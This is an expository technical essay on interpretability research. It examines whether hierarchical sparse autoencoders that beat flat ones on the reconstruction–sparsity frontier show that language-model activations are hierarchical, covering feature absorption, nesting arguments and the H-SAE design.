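# Does a better reconstruction–sparsity frontier show that activations are hierarchical? Comparing flat and hierarchical sparse dictionaries

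## Sparse dictionaries, the frontier, and the inference to hierarchy

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions in a vector space, with a rule for rebuilding a given vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, fit such dictionaries to a network's activations. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one image. A flat dictionary imposes no dependence between directions, while a hierarchical dictionary uses its architecture or training loss to make specific directions depend on general ones, such as "corgi" on "dog". Since 2025, several groups have reported that their hierarchical dictionaries rebuild activations at least as accurately as flat ones while using equally few directions at a time. How far these results support the natural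 reading, that the activations are themselves hierarchical, depends on what the researchers measured and on what "hierarchical" means.

### The sparse autoencoder

Two assumptions lie behind the whole enterprise, and Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, state both formally. The linear representation hypothesis gives every feature of the input its own vector $f_i$ and takes an activation $x$ to be, roughly, a weighted sum of the vectors of the features present:

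$$x \approx \alpha_1 f_1 + \dots + \alpha_k f_k, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

The sparsity hypothesis is the further claim that $k$ is much smaller than the number of coordinates in $x$. The total number of features may still be far larger than the number of coordinates.

Nobody knows the feature vectors in advance, so a dictionary has to learn them from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The version that recurs as the flat baseline in later comparisons comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It has an encoder and a decoder:

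$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input $x$ and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row for each unit of the code, or latent. This gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The column is the latent's atom, the direction it contributes to $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small.

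Older SAEs had no such cut-off. They kept every positive score and added a penalty on the sum of the scores to the loss, which also shrinks the scores that ought to stay large. With TopK, the designer picks $k$. Choosing the latents takes only one matrix multiplication and a sort, even though the dictionary can be very large (Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4). But the $k$ highest-scoring latents are not necessarily the $k$ whose atoms would rebuild $x$ best.

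### Sparsity, error and the frontier

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input, with lower values meaning sparser activations. A TopK dictionary fixes the count at $k$ for every input, while other rules let it vary. For example, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a rule that keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs can have more than $k$ active latents and others fewer.

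Error has two common measures. Variance explained compares the dictionary with the laziest possible reconstruction, which always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

The lazy reconstruction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Downstream loss instead measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the activation is replaced mid-computation with its reconstruction. The two measures do not always change together. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-1.7B at target L0 values of 80 and 160, and evaluated them on text not used in training. Doubling L0 had little effect on variance explained, but it generally improved downstream loss.

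Now plot error against L0, with one point for each trained dictionary. The frontier of a family of dictionaries is the lower edge of its cloud of points, the lowest error that the family reaches at each level of sparsity:

$$F_A(k) = \min\{\,\text{error}(D) : D \in A,\ \text{L0}(D) = k\,\}.$$

One frontier dominates another if its error is no higher at every L0 and strictly lower at some L0. Two frontiers match if the gap between them is no larger than the spread among repeated training runs. They cross if one family has lower error at small L0 and the other has lower error at large L0, in which case which family is better depends on the L0 chosen.

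In published comparisons, one frontier may lie above another, roughly match it, or cross it. With 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found a better trade-off for TopK than for the older penalty method, and a comparable one for TopK and gated SAEs. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, but had better downstream loss only at $k = 16$. Whether the frontiers of two families cross can therefore depend on the measure used.

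A published frontier plots the best runs that were trained rather than the minimum in the definition, so it reflects the quality of the training as well as the capacity of the family. A lower frontier also does not always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could keep an atom for every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They also consider it unfair to compare errors between dictionaries of different widths, because extra atoms make a low error easier to reach.

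### Four things "hierarchical" can mean

*The statistical sense.* The specific feature occurs only where the general one does: no corgi without a dog. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage. They count a latent $p$ as a candidate parent of a latent $c$ when

$$\frac{\#\{x : p \text{ and } c \text{ both active}\}}{\#\{x : c \text{ active}\}} > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. They also show how little a high ratio proves. In one of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a latent with no readable meaning is active on 20% of the test tokens, and it covers most of the interpretable specific latents perfectly. In another, a latent for time expressions ("weekdays", "morning") perfectly covers a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it is weakly active on those words too. Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage is necessary for a parent–child pair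 but not sufficient, and they add a geometric test: both atoms must point along the true direction of the child concept, which they estimate with a separately trained linear classifier.

A learned dictionary's statistics may also differ from those of the data. Many hierarchical dictionaries use parent gating, which allows a child latent to be active only when its parent is active. Gating forces the ratio to 1 for every assigned pair, regardless of the data. A flat dictionary can instead make the ratio too low through feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive where a specific one is active.

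*The geometric sense.* This one concerns where the vectors lie. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a child concept as its parent plus a difference vector. Put that way the claim is empty, since any vector equals any other vector plus the difference between them. The content lies in an orthogonality condition. In the example that Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) used when they presented the paper at the ICLR conference,

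$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}).$$

Multiplying this out gives $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \ell_{\text{mammal}} = \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2$, so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a part perpendicular to it. The same is true of the vectors for bird and fish, so the difference between the mammal and bird vectors is also perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues derived the relation from assumptions about how concept vectors should work, then checked it on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 language models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by "is a kind of" relations.

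*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical reply, reports that the original code produces the same orthogonality for categories filled with random objects and for a random, untrained matrix of word vectors. Joy and sadness also came out orthogonal, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The paper argues that the cause is whitening, a preliminary step that rescales the space and pushes the word vectors towards mutual orthogonality. High dimension accounts for much of the rest, since in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.02.

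A toy case of theirs makes the point. Give six tokens mutually orthogonal unit vectors, declare the tokens a, b and c to be "bleggs", and call a a "lant". If the blegg vector is the mean of its three members, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0,$$

although somebody made the categories up a moment ago. (The critics write the blegg vector as the sum of its members, for which the product is −2. The mean is what Park and colleagues' condition on the length of a concept vector requires, and with it the objection goes through.)

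Orthogonality alone is therefore weak evidence of a geometric hierarchy. It also may not hold in the space where sparse dictionaries are trained. Park and colleagues estimated their concept vectors from the model's output word vectors, after whitening. An SAE usually reconstructs activations from inside the network and measures its error in Euclidean distance, and the angles between concepts can be different there.

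In the generative sense of hierarchy, the process that produced the data follows a tree, choosing "animal", then "bird", then "owl". This is clear for synthetic data, because the experimenter writes the tree. It is less clear for real text, and Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how much hierarchical geometry can arise from the weaker assumption that two words appear near each other more often the closer they are in WordNet. In their fitted curve, the co-occurrence measure falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step along the tree. They prove that, with this kind of decay, the main axes of variation among word vectors split the taxonomy from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, the leading axis is roughly constant, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and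 flowers from trees.

Nava and Wyart found this pattern both in word2vec, a simple method for building word vectors from co-occurrence counts, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. A random matrix would not be expected to line up with WordNet in that order, so this is better evidence of geometric hierarchy than the orthogonality was. But pairwise word counts are enough to produce the pattern, so it doesn't require the text to have been generated by a tree-structured process.

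In the *computational* sense, activations are hierarchical if the network uses the tree. For example, a later layer would pick out "dog" and process corgis as dogs, with the breed as a refinement. Park and colleagues' idea of a concept vector leans toward this sense, since steering a model from bird to fish should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal at all. But Nava and Wyart argue that if word counts already produce the geometry, it "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism".

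Reconstruction error depends only on the activations and the dictionary. It could therefore be direct evidence about hierarchy in the statistical and geometric senses, which concern what directions occur in the activations and which of them occur together. It is only indirect evidence about the generative sense, because if a tree-shaped process and some other process produce the same distribution of activations, every dictionary has the same expected error on both. Variance explained provides no evidence about the computational sense, since scrambling the weights of every later layer would leave it unchanged. Measuring downstream loss does involve running the later layers, so it can show that a reconstruction preserved the information they depend on, but not that they use a tree.

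### The inference, premise by premise

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, offer a working example. They took Park and colleagues' geometry as their starting point, built parent gating into the architecture, and trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. Their dictionaries explained more variance than TopK dictionaries and did less damage to downstream loss. They had asked whether one could improve the trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability "by exploiting the hierarchical structure of semantics", and they answered yes. They do not claim that the reconstruction numbers prove the activations hierarchical, and they warn that better reconstruction may not mean much by itself. Still, one can only exploit a structure that is there, and a reader will easily take the remaining step.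 Spelled out, the step is this:

1. The hierarchical dictionary matches or beats the flat one in reconstruction.
2. The comparison is at equal sparsity.
3. This would be unlikely if the activations were not hierarchical.

Therefore the activations are probably hierarchical.

Premise 1 is a matter of record, to be checked dictionary by dictionary and measure by measure. Premise 2 looks like bookkeeping, but L0 is only one way to price a code, and the number of bits needed to send it (its description length) can rank the same dictionaries differently. Premise 3 carries most of the weight. In terms of odds,

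$$\frac{P(\text{hier.}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{not hier.}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{hier.})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not hier.})}\times\frac{P(\text{hier.})}{P(\text{not hier.})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hierarchical dictionary would win nine times in ten on hierarchical data. If it would win only one time in ten on other data, a win raises the probability that the data is hierarchical from 50% to 90%. If it would win six times in ten on other data, the same win raises the probability only to 60%. The published win is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires tests on data without a hierarchy. The argument must also use "hierarchical" in the same sense from premise 3 to the conclusion. It doesn't if it starts from the co-occurrence of latents and ends with a claim about how the network works.

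An older inference of the same form had better support on this point. Deng and colleagues wanted to infer from the success of sparse coding that activations are sparse sums of feature vectors, so they first checked that their measures could distinguish three synthetic datasets made of sparse sums from three that were not. They then tested token embeddings from several families of small language models, which scored much lower (sparser) than Gaussian noise. They also found that the test may fail when the true features greatly outnumber the dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. A test for hierarchy would need sparse data with no tree structure as its control instead of noise, because the rival hypothesis is that activations are sparse but not hierarchical.

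Premise 1 also combines two arguments. In the "matches" version, the hierarchical dictionary is more restricted than the flat one, because gating forbids combinations of latents that a flat dictionary can use. A restriction that did not fit the data should reduce accuracy, so if accuracy does not fall, the data probably fit the restriction. The strength of this evidence depends on how tight the restriction is. If a parent is active on nearly every token, gating hardly restricts its child and would reduce accuracy little on any data.

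In the "beats" version of the argument, the structure gave the hierarchical dictionary something the flat one lacked. Cao and colleagues report such a result on GPT-2 small, where their tree-shaped dictionary explained more variance than a TopK dictionary across L0 levels from 32 to 80, with about 24,000 latents in each. This seems like the stronger evidence, but it is also the more surprising result. Forbidding combinations of latents cannot by itself make better ones available, because a flat dictionary with the same atoms could use any code that obeys the gating rule.

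## Why the best flat dictionary should not lose

A dictionary with parent gating cannot reconstruct better than a flat dictionary with the same atoms and the same L0 if both use their best available codes. This is true of any data, so if a hierarchical dictionary does reconstruct better, the cause must be something other than its gate.

### The nesting argument

Take a dictionary with $m$ atoms, the columns of a matrix $D$, and an offset $b$. A coding rule $z$ assigns $m$ non-negative numbers to every activation $x$, and the reconstruction is $Dz(x)+b$. A flat dictionary may use any rule within its sparsity budget:

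$$\mathcal{Z}_{\text{flat}}(k)=\{\,z\ge 0 \;:\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_0\le k\,\}.$$

In a gated dictionary each child $c$ has a parent $p(c)$, and the permitted rules are

$$\mathcal{Z}_{\text{tree}}(k)=\{\,z\in\mathcal{Z}_{\text{flat}}(k) \;:\; z_c(x)>0 \Rightarrow z_{p(c)}(x)>0\,\}.$$

The second set is part of the first, and a minimum over a set is never higher than the minimum over a part of it. So for any atoms and offset,

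$$\min_{z\in\mathcal{Z}_{\text{flat}}(k)}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-Dz(x)-b\rVert^2\;\le\;\min_{z\in\mathcal{Z}_{\text{tree}}(k)}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-Dz(x)-b\rVert^2 .$$

This holds for the atoms that suit the gated dictionary best, and a flat dictionary can use other atoms if they give a lower error. Hence $F_{\text{flat}}(k)\le F_{\text{tree}}(k)$, where $F$ is the lowest error over all atoms, offsets and permitted codes. The two are equal when some best flat code also satisfies the gate.

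Under these conditions the probability of a hierarchical win is zero on hierarchical data and zero on all other data, so the "beats" version of the inference has no likelihood ratio to work with. Real comparisons do produce such wins, which means that they break at least one of the conditions. There are five obvious candidates:

- The encoders differ. The proof gives both dictionaries the best code for every activation, which the encoder of an ordinary SAE may miss. A hierarchical design may come with an encoder that computes more, for example one that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before scoring the next. Even the gate is a small extra computation, since it makes a child's activity depend on two scores instead of one.
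- The hierarchical dictionary has more atoms, for instance because its designers added parents on top of as many children as the flat baseline has latents.
- The L0 count leaves something out. If the researchers count active children and not active parents, the two dictionaries have different budgets under the same number.
- The data are finite. The proof compares errors on one and the same distribution. On held-out activations, a restricted dictionary may do better because it had less freedom to fit accidents of the training sample.
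- Training did not find the minimum.

The proof also assumes that both dictionaries minimise the error used to compare them. Training usually minimises squared error, so a hierarchical dictionary that does better only on downstream loss does not contradict the proof.

Training can easily fail, even with a single architecture. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained flat BatchTopK dictionaries on synthetic activations in which 11 known features were active on average. All the runs ended at L0 = 11. A run that started at L0 = 20 and decreased over the first 25,000 steps recovered the features. A run that started at L0 = 2 and increased still had many wrong atoms after 5,000 further steps at L0 = 11. If the starting value of L0 can matter this much, a gate or an extra loss term may also change where training ends up, for reasons unrelated to the structure of the data.

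Cao and colleagues gave their two dictionaries about the same width, so extra atoms can hardly explain their win on GPT-2 small. The other four explanations for that result are still possible but untested.

### When the hierarchy is only in the loss

Some hierarchical dictionaries have no gate at all. A Matryoshka SAE has the encoder and decoder of an ordinary SAE, and its hierarchy comes from the training loss, which asks the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a longer run of latents, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the loss as a sum over nested prefixes of sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width. With TopK or BatchTopK, which need no sparsity penalty, and leaving aside a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, it is

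$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\rVert^2 = E(\theta)+R(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $E$ is the last term, which is the ordinary SAE loss, and $R$ collects the errors of the shorter prefixes. Let $\theta_F$ minimise $E$ and let $\theta_M$ minimise $E+R$. By definition $E(\theta_F)\le E(\theta_M)$, and also $E(\theta_M)+R(\theta_M)\le E(\theta_F)+R(\theta_F)$. Together these give

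$$0\;\le\;E(\theta_M)-E(\theta_F)\;\le\;R(\theta_F)-R(\theta_M).$$

The nested loss therefore never lowers the full dictionary's best achievable error, and it raises that error by at most as much as it reduces the error of the short prefixes.

This version of the argument is stronger than the one for gating because $\theta$ includes the encoder, so the argument doesn't need ideal codes. At equal width and with the same activation rule, flat and Matryoshka training search the same set of SAEs, so encoder class, atom count and L0 count can't explain a difference between them. If a Matryoshka SAE beats its flat counterpart on plain reconstruction, the extra terms either helped training reach a better minimum or helped the dictionary generalise from the training sample.

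The SynthSAEBench tests suggest that the inequality is usually visible on data with a real tree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belonged to 128 trees in which a child could be active only with its parent and siblings could not be active together. They trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Of the five kinds of SAE, the Matryoshka SAEs had the atoms that best matched the true features and the latents that best detected them, but their variance explained was poor. A ranking by reconstruction would therefore not have shown that the hierarchical dictionary was the best at finding the hierarchy. However, the dictionaries were too narrow to hold all the features, so the tests leave open how full-width dictionaries would have done.

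### What L0 charges for a parent

Accurate features go with poor reconstruction partly because activating a parent feature adds to L0. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the example of animals and birds. Suppose "animal" has probability 0.10 and "bird" has probability 0.05, and every bird is an animal. Let $v_A$ be the direction for "animal" and $v_B$ the direction that being a bird adds, so that a bird produces the activation $v_A+v_B$ and any other animal produces $v_A$.

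A dictionary with a parent and a child has the atoms $v_A$ and $v_B$. A dictionary with separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" has the atoms $v_A+v_B$ and $v_A$. Both have two atoms and reconstruct every input perfectly.

| Input | Probability | Active latents, parent plus child | Active latents, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Other animal | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| No animal | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
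| Average (L0) | | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In general, the parent and child latents add $p_A+p_B$ to the average number of active latents, while the separate latents add only $p_A$. (Ayonrinde and colleagues write the conditional probability $p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.5 here, in place of $p_B$, but the average requires $p_B$.) The difference is larger for longer chains. A code that follows the chain from animal to mammal to dog to corgi uses four latents, where a single atom equal to the sum of the four directions would do.

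They conclude that such structures are "never beneficial when optimising for sparsity", and another of their examples shows why a true hierarchy is especially easy for a flat dictionary to flatten. If features A and B are not nested, a dictionary can always lower its L0 by keeping a latent for "A and B together", but it then needs three atoms instead of two, because A and B each still occur alone. If B is nested in A, B never occurs alone, so the merged atom replaces $v_B$ and the dictionary still needs only two atoms.

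A gated dictionary can't lower L0 this way for any pair linked in its tree. If "bird" is a child of "animal", both must be active for every bird, and L0 is 0.15. It could reach 0.10 only by making "bird" a separate root, which would remove the correct link.

### Feature absorption

Trained SAEs do make this saving. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect feature absorption and showed it first on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them exactly. When feature 1 could be active only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs overall, the atom of latent 1 became a combination of features 0 and 1, and latent 0 stopped responding to feature 0 whenever feature 1 was present. The SAE recovered features 2 and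 3, which had no parent or child, as well as before.

Their proof follows the dictionary from one solution to the other by means of a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In the animal example, the encoder row for the parent latent is $v_A-\delta v_B$ and the atom of the child latent is $v_B+\delta v_A$ (with $v_A$ and $v_B$ orthogonal and of length 1). On a bird, the parent latent then has the value $1-\delta$ and the child latent the value 1, and the reconstruction is

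$$(1-\delta)\,v_A+(v_B+\delta v_A)=v_A+v_B .$$

Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The average sum of the codes is $0.05(2-\delta)+0.05$, which falls steadily from 0.15 with no absorption to 0.10 with full absorption. Older SAEs penalize this sum, so each small step towards absorption lowers their loss. The child's atom grows longer as $\delta$ increases, but this explains only part of the fall, since the sum still drops to about 0.12 when atoms are rescaled to length 1. L0, however, stays at 0.15 as long as the parent latent is even slightly active on birds, and drops to 0.10 only at $\delta=1$.

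TopK-style SAEs have no such penalty, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption there too. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k=2$ on twelve features. Ten were independent, each with probability 0.15. The other two were a parent with probability 0.4 and a child that was active on 60% of the inputs that had the parent. Representing these features correctly therefore takes $10\times0.15+0.4+0.24=2.14$ active latents on average, slightly over the budget of 2. With absorption it takes only 1.9. The SAE can use the freed latents for other features, which turns the saving in L0 into lower error at a fixed $k$.

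The effect also appears in language models, though less cleanly. One of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 59, has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S. It does not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activates instead, and its atom contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component from the atom, the latent's large effect on the model's spelling disappeared. They report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs.

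Absorption is not always complete. When the strength of the parent feature varied from input to input, one merged atom could no longer fit every case, and the parent latent stayed weakly active as a correction. Several children can also be present at once, in which case merged atoms would add the parent direction several times over. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a model in which that repetition is actually correct: each of $k$ active children contributes a shared direction $v$ plus its own orthogonal part of squared length $\alpha^2$. The loss is squared error plus a price $\lambda$ for each active latent. With $k=3$ and $\alpha^2=1$, the options cost:

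- $3\lambda$ for three merged child atoms, which reconstruct perfectly;
- $3+\lambda$ for the parent direction alone;
- $2+2\lambda$ for the parent and one child's own part;
- $4\lambda$ for the parent and all three of the children's own parts.

The merged atoms have the lowest loss below $\lambda=1.5$, and the lone parent has the lowest loss above it. No value of $\lambda$ makes the hierarchical code, a parent with refinements, the best choice. (Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the lone parent, so in their sense the children vanish.) Their trained TopK SAEs switched between the two solutions within one latent of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, where the families were largest, the dictionaries kept a parent atom alongside the children's own parts. Training can evidently preserve both levels sometimes, although doing so never minimizes the calculated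 loss.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives that large enough SAEs should recover both parents and children, under assumptions that include exactly one active child at a time. It acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the evidence for absorption. That evidence comes from real SAEs as well as toy models, and the rate of absorption rises with width, when it should fall if larger SAEs solved the problem.

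### Correct atoms can reconstruct worse

Absorption at least leaves the error unchanged. But when L0 is too low for the data, correct atoms have a higher error than incorrect ones, even if the data has no hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used synthetic data with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. The features were randomly correlated, and their probabilities of being active ranged from 0.345 to 0.05. On average 11 were active at once, which the paper calls the true L0. An SAE trained at L0 = 11 learned the features exactly, but one trained at L0 = 5 learned a mixture of features in every latent.

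Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features and also ran it at L0 = 5. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed atoms. The gap comes from the atoms rather than the encoder, because the correct atoms are orthogonal and of equal length, and keeping the largest scores gives the best code for such atoms.

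The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum once some inputs have more active features than the budget allows. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, and the budget leaves room only for latent $i$. Tilting the atom of latent $i$ towards feature $j` by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the error on this input by about $-2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On inputs where $j$ is absent, or where latent $j$ is also active, the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt reduces the total error. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it at L0 = 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and its atoms took on components of correlated features.

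The numerical example in their proof is a hierarchy, although they don't present it as one. Feature 1 (the parent) occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 (the child) on another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. Only one latent may be active at a time. With the correct atoms, the expected error is 0.4, because the SAE misses feature 2 every time. If the first atom is a 60:40 mixture of the two features, the error falls to about 0.154. The example keeps the second atom fixed at feature 2. If the second atom is instead the normalised sum of the two features and the first atom is correct, the error falls to zero, so the best solution is absorption.

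A dictionary can also explain most of the variance with the wrong atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

How much this matters for language models depends on their true L0, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it using two measures. One is the similarity between a dictionary's atoms, which in their toy model is lowest at the true L0. The other is how well a few latents can stand in for a trained classifier. Both measures suggest an L0 of about 200 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the earlier absorption study found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B at L0 values between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. A survey, *Feature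 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also reports work in which the best L0 for the atoms differed from the best for the latents' activity, so a single correct value may not exist. If the right range for a layer is well above the L0 at which researchers compare two dictionaries, then a dictionary's lower error at that L0 is not evidence that its atoms are truer.

### One parent for everything

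The "matches" version of the inference has a different weakness. Anyone can turn a flat dictionary into a gated one by adding a single latent.

Start with any flat dictionary that has L0 = $k$ and an offset $b$. Add one latent whose code is a constant $c>0$ on every input, with any unit vector $u$ as its atom, and change the offset to $b-cu$. The new latent and the new offset cancel:

$$\hat{x}=Dz(x)+cu+(b-cu)=Dz(x)+b .$$

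We can now make every original latent a child of the new one. The parent is always active, so the gate is always open, and the result is a properly gated tree with L0 = $k+1$ and exactly the same error. An ordinary encoder with a bias term can produce the constant. In a TopK SAE, if $c$ is large enough, the parent is always among the $k+1$ highest scores, and the remaining $k$ places go to the same latents as before.

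Combined with the nesting argument, this confines the gated frontier to a narrow band. Writing the number of atoms as a superscript,

$$F^{\,m+1}_{\text{flat}}(k+1)\;\le\;F^{\,m+1}_{\text{tree}}(k+1)\;\le\;F^{\,m}_{\text{flat}}(k).$$

At $k=50$ the two ends differ by one active latent in fifty and one atom in many thousands. Even doubling L0 hardly changed the variance explained by He and colleagues' dictionaries, so a single latent should matter very little. A well-trained gated dictionary that can learn such a tree should therefore match a flat one on any data.

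Nobody would publish a tree with one parent and call it a taxonomy, but dictionaries can come close to it without anyone intending it, as Cao and colleagues' unreadable but widely active latent shows. What makes a gate restrictive is a limit on how often parents are active and on how many children each may have. To see how quickly the cost rises, take 32,000 latents that have nothing to do with one another, of which 50 are active on each input. Divide them at random into equal families and give every family a parent that is active whenever one of its children is. The parents can contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction, so the error stays the same, and what changes is L0:

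| Number of parents | Children per parent | How often each parent is active | Total L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 100% | 51 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 99.5% | 60 |
| 100 | 320 | 39% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5% | 99 |

A meaningless tree with ten parents adds ten active latents, but one with a thousand parents nearly doubles L0. If a gated dictionary with a thousand parents still matched a flat one at equal L0, that would suggest that the active latents come in families, with several children of one parent active together, so that one parent latent is added for several children. This is a statistical kind of hierarchy, but a taxonomy of dog breeds would not necessarily have it. A corgi is not also a poodle, so each active parent has only one active child, and the correct tree needs two active latents where a flat dictionary needs one.

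## Dictionaries with explicit parents and children: designs and results

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific but does not record which general latent a specific one belongs to. Three recent designs do, so a researcher can look up the parent of any latent and check the pair. Two of them, the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, add the contributions of parent and child within one reconstruction. The third, the similarly named HSAE, puts parents and children in separate dictionaries.

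### The H-SAE: a small dictionary under every parent

Muchane and colleagues built the H-SAE around the idea that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a further vector for the breed. The top level is an ordinary TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents per input. Under each of these parents sits a small dictionary of 16 or 64 children, which stays off unless the parent is among the 32. The reconstruction is

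$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}}\Big(z_j d_j+\Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}x\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of active parents and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the code and atom of parent $j$. Take a token in a sentence about corgis, and suppose that "dog" is among the 32. The matrix $\Pi^{\text{down}}$ reduces the activation from 2,304 numbers to 4 (or to 8, if there are 64 children). The small SAE scores its children on those numbers and keeps only the highest, say "corgi". Then $\Pi^{\text{up}}$ turns the result back into a vector of full length, which the H-SAE adds to the contribution of "dog". Keeping one child per parent reflects the assumption that a dog has one breed.

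The main part of the training loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+0.1\,\Big\lVert x-\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}}z_j d_j\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The second term rewards parents for reconstructing the activation without their children, so that they do more than switch their children on and off. Muchane and colleagues also added a penalty on overlap between one parent's encoder row and another parent's atom, and a small penalty on the size of the codes. They tested the penalties on Gemma's output word vectors and judged the resulting trees by eye. The trees looked just as good without either penalty, but they kept the overlap penalty because it prevents dead latents, which almost never activate.

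The billion training activations came from Wikipedia, about half from English articles and the rest from other language editions. The flat baseline was a TopK SAE trained on the same data for the same four epochs, and reconstructed about as well as Google DeepMind's public SAEs for this model. The H-SAE did better than the baseline on both error measures at different widths, with either 16 or 64 children per parent. With 64 children per parent, it matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much compute, an effect Muchane and colleagues call "dramatic".

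The H-SAE, however, is much larger than the flat SAE. With 16,384 parents and 16 children each, it has 278,528 atoms, 17 times as many as a flat SAE with 16,384 latents. The children of one parent share a four-dimensional subspace, so they need fewer parameters than free atoms would, but the H-SAE still has about five times as many parameters as the flat SAE (about nine times with 64 children). Each active parent also adds an active child, so 64 latents contribute to each reconstruction instead of 32. The nesting argument requires equal numbers of atoms and equal L0. This comparison has neither, so the better result can be explained without hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues write that the added capacity improved reconstruction "as expected". They defend the design partly on compute, since a small dictionary uses almost none while its parent is inactive. Compute is a sensible basis for comparing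 two tools, but the comparison is weak evidence about the structure of the data.

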